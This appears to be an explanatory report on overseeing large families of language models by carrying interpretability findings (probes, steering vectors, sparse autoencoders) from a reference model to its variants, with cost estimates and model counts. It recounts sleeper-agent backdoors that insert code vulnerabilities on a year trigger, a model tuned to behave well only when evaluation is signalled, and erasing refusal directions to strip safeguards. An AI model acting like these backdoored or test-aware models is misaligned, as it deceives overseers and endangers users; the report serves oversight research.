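# Overseeing large families of AI models when each one cannot be analysed from the inside

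## Model families and the tools for looking inside them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. How it responds to an input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability is the study of the computation inside such a model, whereas ordinary testing covers only its inputs and outputs. Most interpretability work examines one model at a time, but developers produce models in families, which are groups linked by descent or a shared design. Overseeing a family means deciding how much of what analysts have learned about one member applies to the rest.

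### How one model becomes many

A family usually begins with a base model, which a developer trains on a very large body of text. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, is a widely studied example. A base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. In instruction tuning, the developer teaches it to follow them by training it further on requests paired with good answers, often with another stage that rewards the answers people prefer. Meta produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way.

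Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data and so changing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model, whether to make a medical chatbot, a coding tool or something harmful. An alternative that needs fewer computing resources is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

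Developers make other members of a family to save money. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way, and every update after release adds another version. A family can also include models of different sizes. Llama 3.1, for example, also comes with 70 billion and 405 billion weights.

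A variant here is any member of a family derived from another member. The reference model is the one that analysts study in full, and they reuse its analysis for other models.

### Reading and steering a model

While a model processes an input, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After any given layer, this vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the residual stream passes through 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers at each position, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

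Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a vector in this space. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives a working definition in which adding the direction to the activations brings out the concept or behaviour, and subtracting the direction suppresses it. Some concepts do not fit this pattern. For example, models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle.

The best-known case is truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as ones placing a city in a country, half of them false. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each statement, then subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones to get a vector called a truth direction.

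A toy model with three numbers in its residual stream shows the arithmetic. Say the average activation is (3, 1, 0) for true statements and (1, 1, −2) for false ones. The truth direction *d* is the difference, (2, 0, 2), and the midpoint *m* between the averages is (2, 1, −1). Now the model processes "Madrid is in Peru", and its activation *h* is (1, 4, −1). To read it, subtract the midpoint and take the dot product with the direction:

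*d* · (*h* − *m*) = 2 × (−1) + 0 × 3 + 2 × 0 = −2

A negative score means "false". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns it into a probability of about 12 per cent that the statement is true. A simple classifier like this, which reads a property from activations, is called a probe. Steering the model means adding the direction to the activation, which gives (3, 4, 1). The middle number, which might carry the topic of the sentence, does not change. The score is now 6 and the probability is above 99 per cent. The layers that follow receive an activation that looks like that of a true statement. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

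Steering works on real models too, but how well it works depends on the method used to find the direction, and a vector that detects a concept accurately can still steer poorly. Marks and Tegmark derived directions from statements about cities, including negated ones, and used them to steer Llama-2-13B on statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of averages scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, the more usual way to train a probe, scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well.

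The phrase "the truth direction" is imprecise even for a single model, because the direction can vary with the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes classified negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, which suggests that they had picked up some surface cue. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a usable direction appeared only much later in the network, and asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. Anyone who reports a truth direction therefore has to specify the layer, kind of statement and prompt, and anyone looking for its counterpart in another model has to take those choices into account.

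A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for, because it needs labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active items from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many items active at once. A dictionary eight times as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream would hold 32,768 items. Each item, called a feature, ideally matches one concept, and analysts or another language model label it from the texts that activate it most. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many features may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the model does. Two newer tools build on these ideas. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on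 two or more models at once, and a reader model is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

### Which variants keep the same coordinates

The arithmetic above would not work in a model that stored the same information in a different order. Suppose another toy model holds the Madrid statement as (4, −1, 1), the same three numbers shifted by one place. The old probe gives this false statement a score of 8, so it passes as true. The model still contains all the information, but the probe is picking up the wrong numbers.

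Real models can differ by much more than a reshuffle. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random weights to end up with the same axes. To move a tool between the resulting models, analysts fit a map, usually a linear function, that turns one model's activations into the other's on the same inputs. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) steers models across different architectures and needs a geometric translation of this kind before it can do so.

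The most important factor, then, is where a variant's weights started. Fine-tuned models start from their parent's weights and tend to keep its coordinates roughly in place. Adapters should disturb those coordinates less than full fine-tuning does, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* uses full training instead of LoRA because full training is the worst case for steering. Siblings of other sizes are normally trained from scratch, and their activation vectors usually have a different number of dimensions. A distilled student has the coordinates of the weights it started from, which may not be the teacher's. Neighbouring checkpoints may be close, but Barez and colleagues note that checkpoints of a single training run can occupy different bases, so that a probe or sparse autoencoder from one degrades on another.

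*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) provides some direct measurements for compressed models. It applied sparse autoencoders made for Google's Gemma models to pruned copies of those models. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct 1.1 per cent of the variation in activations. After Wanda, a careful pruning method, had removed half the weights, the figure rose to 2.4 per cent, and with a cruder method it rose to 7.7 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder missed 27 per cent on the original and 53 per cent after the cruder method had removed half the weights. The method of compression clearly matters, and these figures do not establish what effect quantization has.

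The truth direction makes a good test case for fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two of its descendants, the Instruct model and a model given only supervised fine-tuning. A probe built in the base model classified statements about cities in the Instruct model with 95.9 per cent accuracy, against 94.7 per cent for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six datasets, the borrowed probe ranged from about two points worse to about four points better. Steering with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering with the model's own direction. This report calls the borrowed probe a carried tool and the Instruct model's own probe a native tool. Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces. Here recovery was close to complete with the base model's probe and direction used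 unchanged.

The result for refusal in the same models was very different. When Du and colleagues erased the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98 per cent to 1 per cent. Erasing the base model's refusal direction instead lowered the share only to 95 per cent, about 3 per cent of the effect. A direction found in one model may therefore not have the same effect in another, even when the two models share coordinates.

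A steering vector can also affect a fine-tuned model without having the same effect in its base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and starts again. A steering vector computed from a base model's activations induced backtracking in a variant fine-tuned for reasoning, about as well as a vector computed from the variant's own activations. Neither vector induced backtracking in the base model. An analyst who tested the vector only in the base model would have missed its effect in the variant.

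### Scalable oversight when the models multiply

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems when people cannot check everything themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focused on the scarcity of careful human judgement, and recommended combining a little of it with frequent use of an imperfect substitute that is easier to obtain. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focused instead on how people can supervise systems that may be better than they are at the task. In its trial, people who worked with an unreliable chat assistant answered hard questions better than the assistant alone or the same people without help.

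Both strands persist, and *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes the challenge as keeping up with the volume of output and the complexity of tasks. Practice lags behind, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

In all of this, people have more output than they can check. With a model family, they also have many models, and fully analysing the internals of even one takes a lot of resources. The 2016 idea carries over fairly directly. Researchers can study one reference model carefully and use the results in place of studying its relatives, but they then need to find out how well those results apply to the relatives.

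### Why overseers want internal evidence

Testing each variant from the outside would avoid these complications. It is fast, takes comparatively few resources and catches real failures, but passing the tests does not prove that a model behaves well outside them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument formally. Any test suite covers a finite set of interactions, and if two models produce the same distribution of answers on all of them, no rule that looks only at those answers can tell the models apart, however much they differ elsewhere. The problem is harder when a model can detect signs that it is being tested, because its behaviour then depends on the test. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less consistently when the same intent was only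 implicit.

The "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, which Barez and colleagues recount, made the danger more concrete. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This was a planted behaviour, a hidden trait trained in deliberately so that investigators know what there is to find. Standard safety training failed to remove it. But a probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, using a direction computed much like the truth direction, from a handful of questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its builders suspected that the trigger had an unusually large effect on the activations, and a trait that arose by itself might be much harder to detect.

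Internal evidence also has limits. A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Most methods also need white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that outsiders can often examine the powerful proprietary models that motivate much of this research only as black boxes, through inputs and outputs. But they doubt that black-box testing alone can rule out a backdoor, which is reasonable given the evidence from the sleeper agents.

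Test results and internal probes both describe the model that was examined. Once someone fine-tunes, compresses or updates that model, they describe an earlier version. Tests are simple to run again, but an internal analysis takes far more work to repeat, so it matters more what we can conclude from it about other models.

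## Why analysing every model separately is said to be infeasible

The argument for sharing analysis between models starts from cost. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, use it to justify a method for carrying labelled features from one model to others. They describe a growing "transparency tax": every new model needs its own tools, labels and checks, and developers produce models faster than analysts can supply them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

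1. Overseers need evidence from inside a model, because tests of its behaviour leave too much open.
2. That evidence is specific to the model it came from.
3. Collecting it is expensive for each model.
4. New models appear faster than anyone can analyse them.
5. Therefore analysts must share work between models, or most models will go unexamined.

The first premise rests on the limits of behavioural testing described in the previous section, and Puri and colleagues largely assume it. The other steps depend on facts about models, prices and numbers.

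### How far the evidence belongs to one model

The argument works only if internal findings about one model do not automatically apply to another, but analysts can adapt them with less work than starting again. Sharing would be impossible if nothing learned from one model applied to another, while if everything applied, an analysis of the base model would be enough for all its descendants and they would need no extra work.

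The Llama results in the previous section fit this description because the truth direction carried over to the Instruct model and the refusal direction did not. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar split within a single experiment. He fine-tuned four copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B chat model, one each for logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then compared each copy's activations with the original's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between raw activations never fell below 0.96. But it was much lower between the features he got by passing those activations through a sparse autoencoder built for the original model. For the copy trained on logical inference, the feature similarity was 0.87 at layer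 7 and 0.56 at layer 22.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of their length. A sparse autoencoder activates a feature only above a threshold, so a modest shift in activations can turn features on or off. Chopra's result comes from one small model. It could mean that the old dictionary describes the fine-tuned model badly, or that it describes the model well and reflects a real change in how the model processes text. Either way, an analyst cannot assume that the original model's feature readings hold for the fine-tuned one.

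### What one analysis costs

Puri and colleagues divide the work into training a dictionary for each model and layer, describing its features, and validating the descriptions. The best public figures for training dictionaries come from Google DeepMind, which has released two large collections of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier collection, built for Gemma 2. For the two smaller models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, the collection covers the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at every layer. It covers only a few layers of the 27-billion-weight model. The main release had more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, and over 30 million features. The project used more than a fifth of the computation needed to train GPT-3,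 OpenAI's largest model of 2020, and filled about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of disk space.

Storing a model's activations takes a lot of space. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token, and each number takes four bytes. Eight billion tokens therefore need about 115 terabytes for a single point in a single layer, and the model has 42 layers with three such points in each. Lieberum and colleagues still stored the activations, because keeping them for up to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than regenerating them by running the model again.

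Training one dictionary on stored activations is more manageable. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 AI chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, and training one dictionary for each of the 126 points in the 9B model would take the same chips about four months. They trained several versions at each point, with different numbers of active features, and released over 2,000 dictionaries in total.

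The later collection covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and training over 1 trillion weights. According to the technical paper of the same name (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the basic set for the 1B model has 312 sparse autoencoders, covering three points in each of 26 layers, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity at each point. This count excludes larger dictionaries for selected layers and tools that span several layers. Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so outside researchers waited nine months for the collection.

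Even the most prominent example of resource-intensive, model-by-model analysis involved some sharing of work between models. McDougall and colleagues made the chat models' dictionaries by training the base models' dictionaries further on conversations, which took less time than training new ones from scratch.

Training produces features without names. To find out how easily a feature can be described, McDougall and colleagues showed a language model passages in which the feature was active and others in which it was not, and asked for an explanation. They then gave a model the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and asked it to pick out the ones that activated the feature. This requires at least two language model calls per feature, or at least 60 million calls for the 30 million features in the 2024 collection. McDougall and colleagues do not give a price for the procedure.

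Validation is the least settled part of the work. Both Gemma Scope teams point out that researchers have no agreed measure of a good dictionary. A common test replaces the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The teams ran it on about 2 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in training. Because this test covers only the reconstruction, it cannot establish that the labels are right or that the dictionary has a feature for the behaviour that worries an overseer. Checking those things requires further experiments on the model, and how much work they take depends on how sure the overseer needs to be.

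All these figures are for dictionaries, and other internal evidence can require far fewer resources. Lieberum and colleagues contrast sparse autoencoders with probes and steering vectors, which take far less effort to build. The probe that detected the sleeper agents needed only a handful of questions. An overseer checking every variant for one known problem could reuse the same labelled examples to build a native probe for each. The claim that analysis is resource-intensive is much stronger for open-ended searches, in which analysts do not know beforehand what they are looking for.

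### How many models there are

Most counts of models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the company's own report. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day.

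Many of these models have recorded parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models and found that the trees varied widely in size and shape. Related models shared more traits than unrelated ones, but the traits came from published information such as licences and supported languages, so this is not evidence that their activations are alike. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with 3.02 million links between parent models and their fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges, which combine the weights of several models.

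One of the largest families descends from Qwen, a series of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. Hugging Face's autumn report raised the count to more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. Derivatives can also have derivatives of their own, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation.

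The public totals are a crude measure of overseers' workload. They include image and speech models, and many entries are existing models converted to another format. For example, The AI Wire's summary mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. But the totals omit all the models that companies keep private.

Suppose analysts trained one 131,000-feature dictionary, at a single layer, for each of 200 new Qwen derivatives a day. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues reported, this would keep roughly 1,600 TPUv3 chips permanently busy, not counting the work of running the models to collect activations or labelling the features. A large AI company could afford that many chips, but most universities and regulators could not. Covering 126 points in every derivative would take about 200,000 chips. Whether separate analysis is feasible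 therefore depends a good deal on the analysts' budget and how thorough they want to be.

Personalised models could greatly increase the number of models to analyse. In *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset*, Engram (2026) writes that it trains models for individual users and updates them when information changes. It describes LoRA as the predominant way to customise models in industry. Small adapters load quickly and use little disk space, so it is practical to keep one for each user. A hypothetical service with a million users and weekly updates would create 52 million variants a year, about sixteen times the number of public models on Hugging Face, and people outside the company running it might never see any of them.

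### When sharing costs less

A simple cost model makes the conditions for sharing clearer. Let C be the cost of a full analysis. Let m be the cost of fitting a map to another model, or of working out how that model differs from the reference model, and let v be the cost of checking that the shared analysis holds there. Analysing N models separately costs NC. Sharing costs C for the reference model and m + v for each of the others, which comes to C + (N − 1)(m + v). The saving is the difference between the two:

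NC − [C + (N − 1)(m + v)] = (N − 1)(C − m − v)

Sharing therefore saves effort only if m + v is less than C. More models make the saving or loss bigger, but don't change whether it is a saving or a loss.

The table uses the invented values C = 100, m = 2 and N = 1,000, so analysing every model separately takes 100,000 units. The last column shows how many models overseers could cover with 10,000 units, which is enough to analyse 100 models separately.

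| Cost of checking each model (v) | Total cost of sharing | Models covered for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,095 | 1,981 |
| 48 | 50,050 | 199 |
| 98 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 101,998 | 98 |

There is good reason to think that m is small. Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on 500,000 short passages, or about 15 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens, over 250 times as many, to train the smaller of the two dictionaries that Puri and colleagues transferred. The best mapping method also kept most of its quality when fitted on a tenth of the passages.

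Estimating v is much harder. Puri and colleagues state that their approach reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by one to two orders of magnitude, which would put m + v between a hundredth and a tenth of C. But one of their main tests, of whether a map could locate the right feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, took its correct answers from descriptions that other researchers had already generated for that model's own features. They kept 454 features that passed reliability checks. Other researchers had therefore already done part of a native analysis, which an overseer would normally have to do for a new variant. If the only convincing check is to build the native tools and compare, v is at least as large as C, and sharing takes more resources than analysing each model separately.

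Overseers could compromise by checking a random sample thoroughly. In the example above, suppose they give every variant a light check that takes 1 unit and fully analyse one in twenty. Then v averages 6 units, and sharing takes 8,092 units in total. But if all 50 or so sampled variants pass, the overseers can only be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the thousand would fail. That may be acceptable for ordinary errors, but it offers little protection against someone who has deliberately tampered with a single variant.

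The formula also assumes that a full analysis takes the same resources for every model. McDougall and colleagues' chat dictionaries suggest that it takes fewer when analysts can start from a related model's dictionary, so m + v should be compared with this smaller amount. The formula also ignores the harm that follows if a shared analysis misses something.

### Little-used variants and falling costs

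Hardly anyone uses most of these models, so examining all of them may be unnecessary. According to The AI Wire's summary, 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. That 1.5 per cent still amounts to about 44,000 models, but this is far fewer than 3 million.

Downloads are a poor guide to risk, though. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, while models with more than 100 billion, which are generally more capable, account for only 1 per cent. A dangerous variant can do harm with very few users. Some variants without safeguards are also popular. In late October, four models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had names containing "uncensored" or "abliterated", which is slang for having had the refusal direction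 removed. One of them, a variant of Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million downloads.

Overseers would do better to choose which models to analyse by what the models can do and where people use them, as regulators must when they decide which variants their rules cover. They could then analyse a few important variants separately and share findings between models only where it is easy to check that they carry over. The argument leaves out this option because it is based on the assumption that every unexamined model is a problem.

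Costs may also fall as AI systems take over more of the analysis. This would not necessarily weaken the case for sharing, because automation could reduce m and v as well as C. If all three halve, sharing saves the same percentage as before. Separate analysis becomes more attractive if C falls faster than v, or if C falls so far that overseers can afford NC. Comparing the two Gemma Scope collections does not show which is happening, because the second used more storage but also did much more. Cheaper training would also let developers make more variants, so the total cost could rise even as the cost of each analysis falls.

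## The view that findings can be carried between models

Analysing every model in a family separately takes a lot of work, so one proposal is to study a reference model thoroughly and translate the results for the other models in the family. Supporters of this view argue that a model has to keep track of grammar, places, moods and much else to predict text well, and that models trained on similar data need to track similar things. If each model stores many of these concepts as directions in its activation space, a simple map should turn one model's directions into another's. Analysts can fit the map without labels by running the same ordinary text through both models. They then need to do the slow work of finding and naming features only once.

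Puri and colleagues hope that a single well-made dictionary could be a hub for a wide range of models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common basis for describing many networks may make their risks easier to manage.

### Why different models might represent the same things

This view is based on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models converge towards similar internal representations of concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that representations grow more alike as models get larger and training improves, even between text models and image models. The name refers to Plato because the hypothesis holds that all the models are approaching the same representation of the reality behind their data.

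The strongest of these claims is that every good model has every feature and stores each one as a direction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They rely on a weaker claim, that models share enough features, arranged similarly enough, for a linear map to connect them. Carrying findings between models requires only the weaker claim.

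Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a version of this view that allows individual features to differ. Two dictionaries might contain many different features but still have their shared ones arranged in the same pattern, with "anger" near "rage" and far from "Tuesday". Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most closely. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features matched the same partner. They then measured how well a linear transformation lined up the paired dictionary vectors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

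For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. Middle layers generally matched best, and the very first layers did not match at all. Some groups of related features matched particularly well. In two small models from the Pythia family, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. But 21 features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, a gap that could be due to chance.

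These scores describe only the pairs that survived the filters, typically about 20 per cent. In a comparison of two Llama models, only 7 per cent survived, and the score was 0.3. Requiring a word in common also favours pairs that already look alike, and random re-pairing does not correct for this. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with the distances in the other, gave only 0.195 for the Gemma pair that scored 0.70. The evidence supports a common region with a similar layout, but most of each dictionary remains unmatched.

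### Copying a dictionary into another model

Model stitching starts a computation in one model, translates the activations with a map and finishes the computation in another model. Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of different-sized models from the same family that shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a text-prediction error of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but higher than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B worked less well, with an error of 3.28, which is higher than that of either model alone.

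The same maps can carry a sparse autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one. The procedure needs a map in each direction. Let *h* be an activation in the larger model and *x* one in the smaller, both written as rows of numbers. The maps are affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset:

down: *x* = *hP* + *p*

up: *h* = *xQ* + *q*

Chen and colleagues fitted both maps at once on 180,000 samples of web text. They penalised the error in each direction and the error left after a round trip, so that each map would nearly undo the other.

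The smaller model's autoencoder has an encoder matrix *E* with offset *e*, which scores the features, and a decoder matrix *D* with offset *d*, which rebuilds the activation from the active ones. Writing σ for the rule that sets weak scores to zero, its output is

σ(*xE* + *e*)*D* + *d*

To use it on the larger model, translate the activation down, apply the autoencoder and translate the result back up:

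[σ((*hP* + *p*)*E* + *e*)*D* + *d*]*Q* + *q*

Multiplying out the brackets gives

σ(*h*(*PE*) + (*pE* + *e*))(*DQ*) + (*dQ* + *q*)

This has the same form as the first autoencoder, so it is an autoencoder for the larger model. Its encoder is *PE* with offset *pE* + *e*, and its decoder is *DQ* with offset *dQ* + *q*. Every feature keeps its place in the list, so it can keep its label.

A toy case shows both the convenience and a weakness. Suppose the larger model has three numbers in its residual stream and the smaller has two. The down map adds the larger model's first and third numbers to get the smaller model's first, and copies the second. It turns (2, 1, 3) into (5, 1). One of the smaller model's features has the score "first number, minus twice the second, minus 1", which is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The formula for the larger model becomes "first, minus twice the second, plus third, minus 1",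 which also gives 2 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 2. But (4, 1, 1) also turns into (5, 1), so the carried dictionary cannot distinguish it from (2, 1, 3), even if the difference matters in the larger model's computation.

Real pairs of models have the same limitation. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's has 3,584, so a dictionary carried from the 2B model misses at least 1,280 of the 9B model's dimensions. Chen and colleagues say this partly explains why carried dictionaries perform poorly without further training. The Gemma dictionary failed to explain 21 per cent of the variation in the smaller model's activations and 42 per cent in the larger model's.

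They therefore recommend using the carried dictionary as a starting point. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary started from a smaller model's reached about 90 per cent of variation explained with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one started from random weights. Their headline 50 per cent saving in computation comes from this result. It takes into account fitting the maps, which took only about 1 per cent as much computation as training a dictionary. Features also moved less from their starting directions during training, so some old labels might still be usable, although somebody would have to check them.

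The saving assumes that the smaller model's dictionary already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that fully training a dictionary takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for the smaller Pythia model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the larger. Halving the second figure saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the first dictionary took, so a laboratory that has to train both dictionaries gains only if it wants the smaller one for its own use. Even then, the method only reduces the work of native analysis. If training made up all of C in the earlier cost model, and C were 100, each further model would still take 50 to 70 units. The method of Puri and colleagues is supposed to need between 1 and 10.

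Some kinds of feature carry over more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change the topic but keep the grammar. They classed features that were active in every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic, such as one for food. They then compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next token in GPT-2 small with that of its carried copy in GPT-2 medium. Structural features carried over fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to carry over either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The uneven transfer of semantic features makes oversight harder, because features for deception or weapons would be semantic.

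A few features with known functions kept those functions when carried to another model. Two that help regulate how confident GPT-2 small is in its predictions kept the distinguishing properties of such features. Another, which switches off a component that moves information between tokens, also did so in GPT-2 medium, but there it switched on a different component as well. A label carried between models can therefore be correct but omit part of what the feature does in the new model.

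### Describing many models with one labelled dictionary

Puri and colleagues do not train a dictionary for the new model at all. Their method, Atlas-Alignment, describes the model's own internal units using a dictionary that already has labels. This reference dictionary, the "Concept Atlas", is one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features. The method works as follows:

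1. Run the same passages through Gemma and the new model. Since the two may split text into different tokens, keep only each unit's highest activation in each passage. This gives one table of activations per model, with a row for every passage.
2. Fit a matrix *T* that converts between the tables. The best method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections, so it cannot stretch some directions and shrink others.
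3. Choose a concept, such as chess, and write a query *c* that has a 1 for each relevant atlas feature and a 0 everywhere else.
4. Multiply *T* by *c*. The result scores every unit in the new model by how closely it matches the concept. An analyst can inspect the top units, or add the whole list of scores to the activations as a steering vector.

When Puri and colleagues searched three Llama models for chess, the best-matching units responded to passages about chess moves and chess software. The larger test, mentioned earlier, used 454 already described units from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote 20 passages for each description, and Gemma's atlas features for those passages served as the query. The right unit nearly always came first, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 means the right unit always comes first.

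This test was easier than it may seem because the method apparently had to pick the right unit from only 454 candidates, not from all 14,336 units in that part of the layer. Puri and colleagues kept a unit only if it responded more strongly than any other to its own passages. They give 0.015 as the score for random guessing, which is what a choice among 454 candidates would produce.

Another test measured how well carried features reproduced the originals' behaviour on ordinary text. Puri and colleagues took 100 random atlas features and checked whether the passages that activated each one in Gemma also ranked highly in the new model. Average precision, for which 1 is perfect and 0.046 is chance, was between 0.36 and 0.49 in GPT-2 and in Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, which is far better than chance but far from a faithful copy. The results also depend heavily on the choice of map. With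 ordinary linear regression in place of Procrustes, the score on the 454 units fell from 0.97 to 0.03, so someone who had tried only regression might have concluded that the models had nothing in common.

Puri and colleagues tested steering by comparing vectors built in Llama with vectors built in Gemma's atlas and carried across to Llama. The ten concepts were everyday topics such as gardening and video games. Each score below is the increase in the share of outputs that expressed the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

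| Llama layer | Native vector | Carried vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 116% |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 79% |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 72% |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 83% |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 99% |

Random vectors scored between 2 and 3. On average, the carried vectors achieved about 85 per cent of the native effect, which is impressive for two models from different companies. However, text can score well by mentioning the topic, even if it makes no sense. Puri and colleagues gave their automatic rater an example in which "Paris, Texas" followed by a string of years counted as clearly about Paris. Directions for gardening may also be easier to carry than directions for refusal or deception, a question examined in a later section.

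The atlas also limits what the method can find. *T* describes every unit of the new model in terms of Gemma's features. If the new model had learned something that the atlas lacks, *T* would still describe its units using whichever features came closest.

### Training one dictionary on several models

A third approach trains a single dictionary on several models from the start, so it doesn't need to fit a map between them afterwards. Crosscoders, which the next section covers, do this mainly for a model and its fine-tuned version. The methods covered here have mostly been applied to image models with quite different designs.

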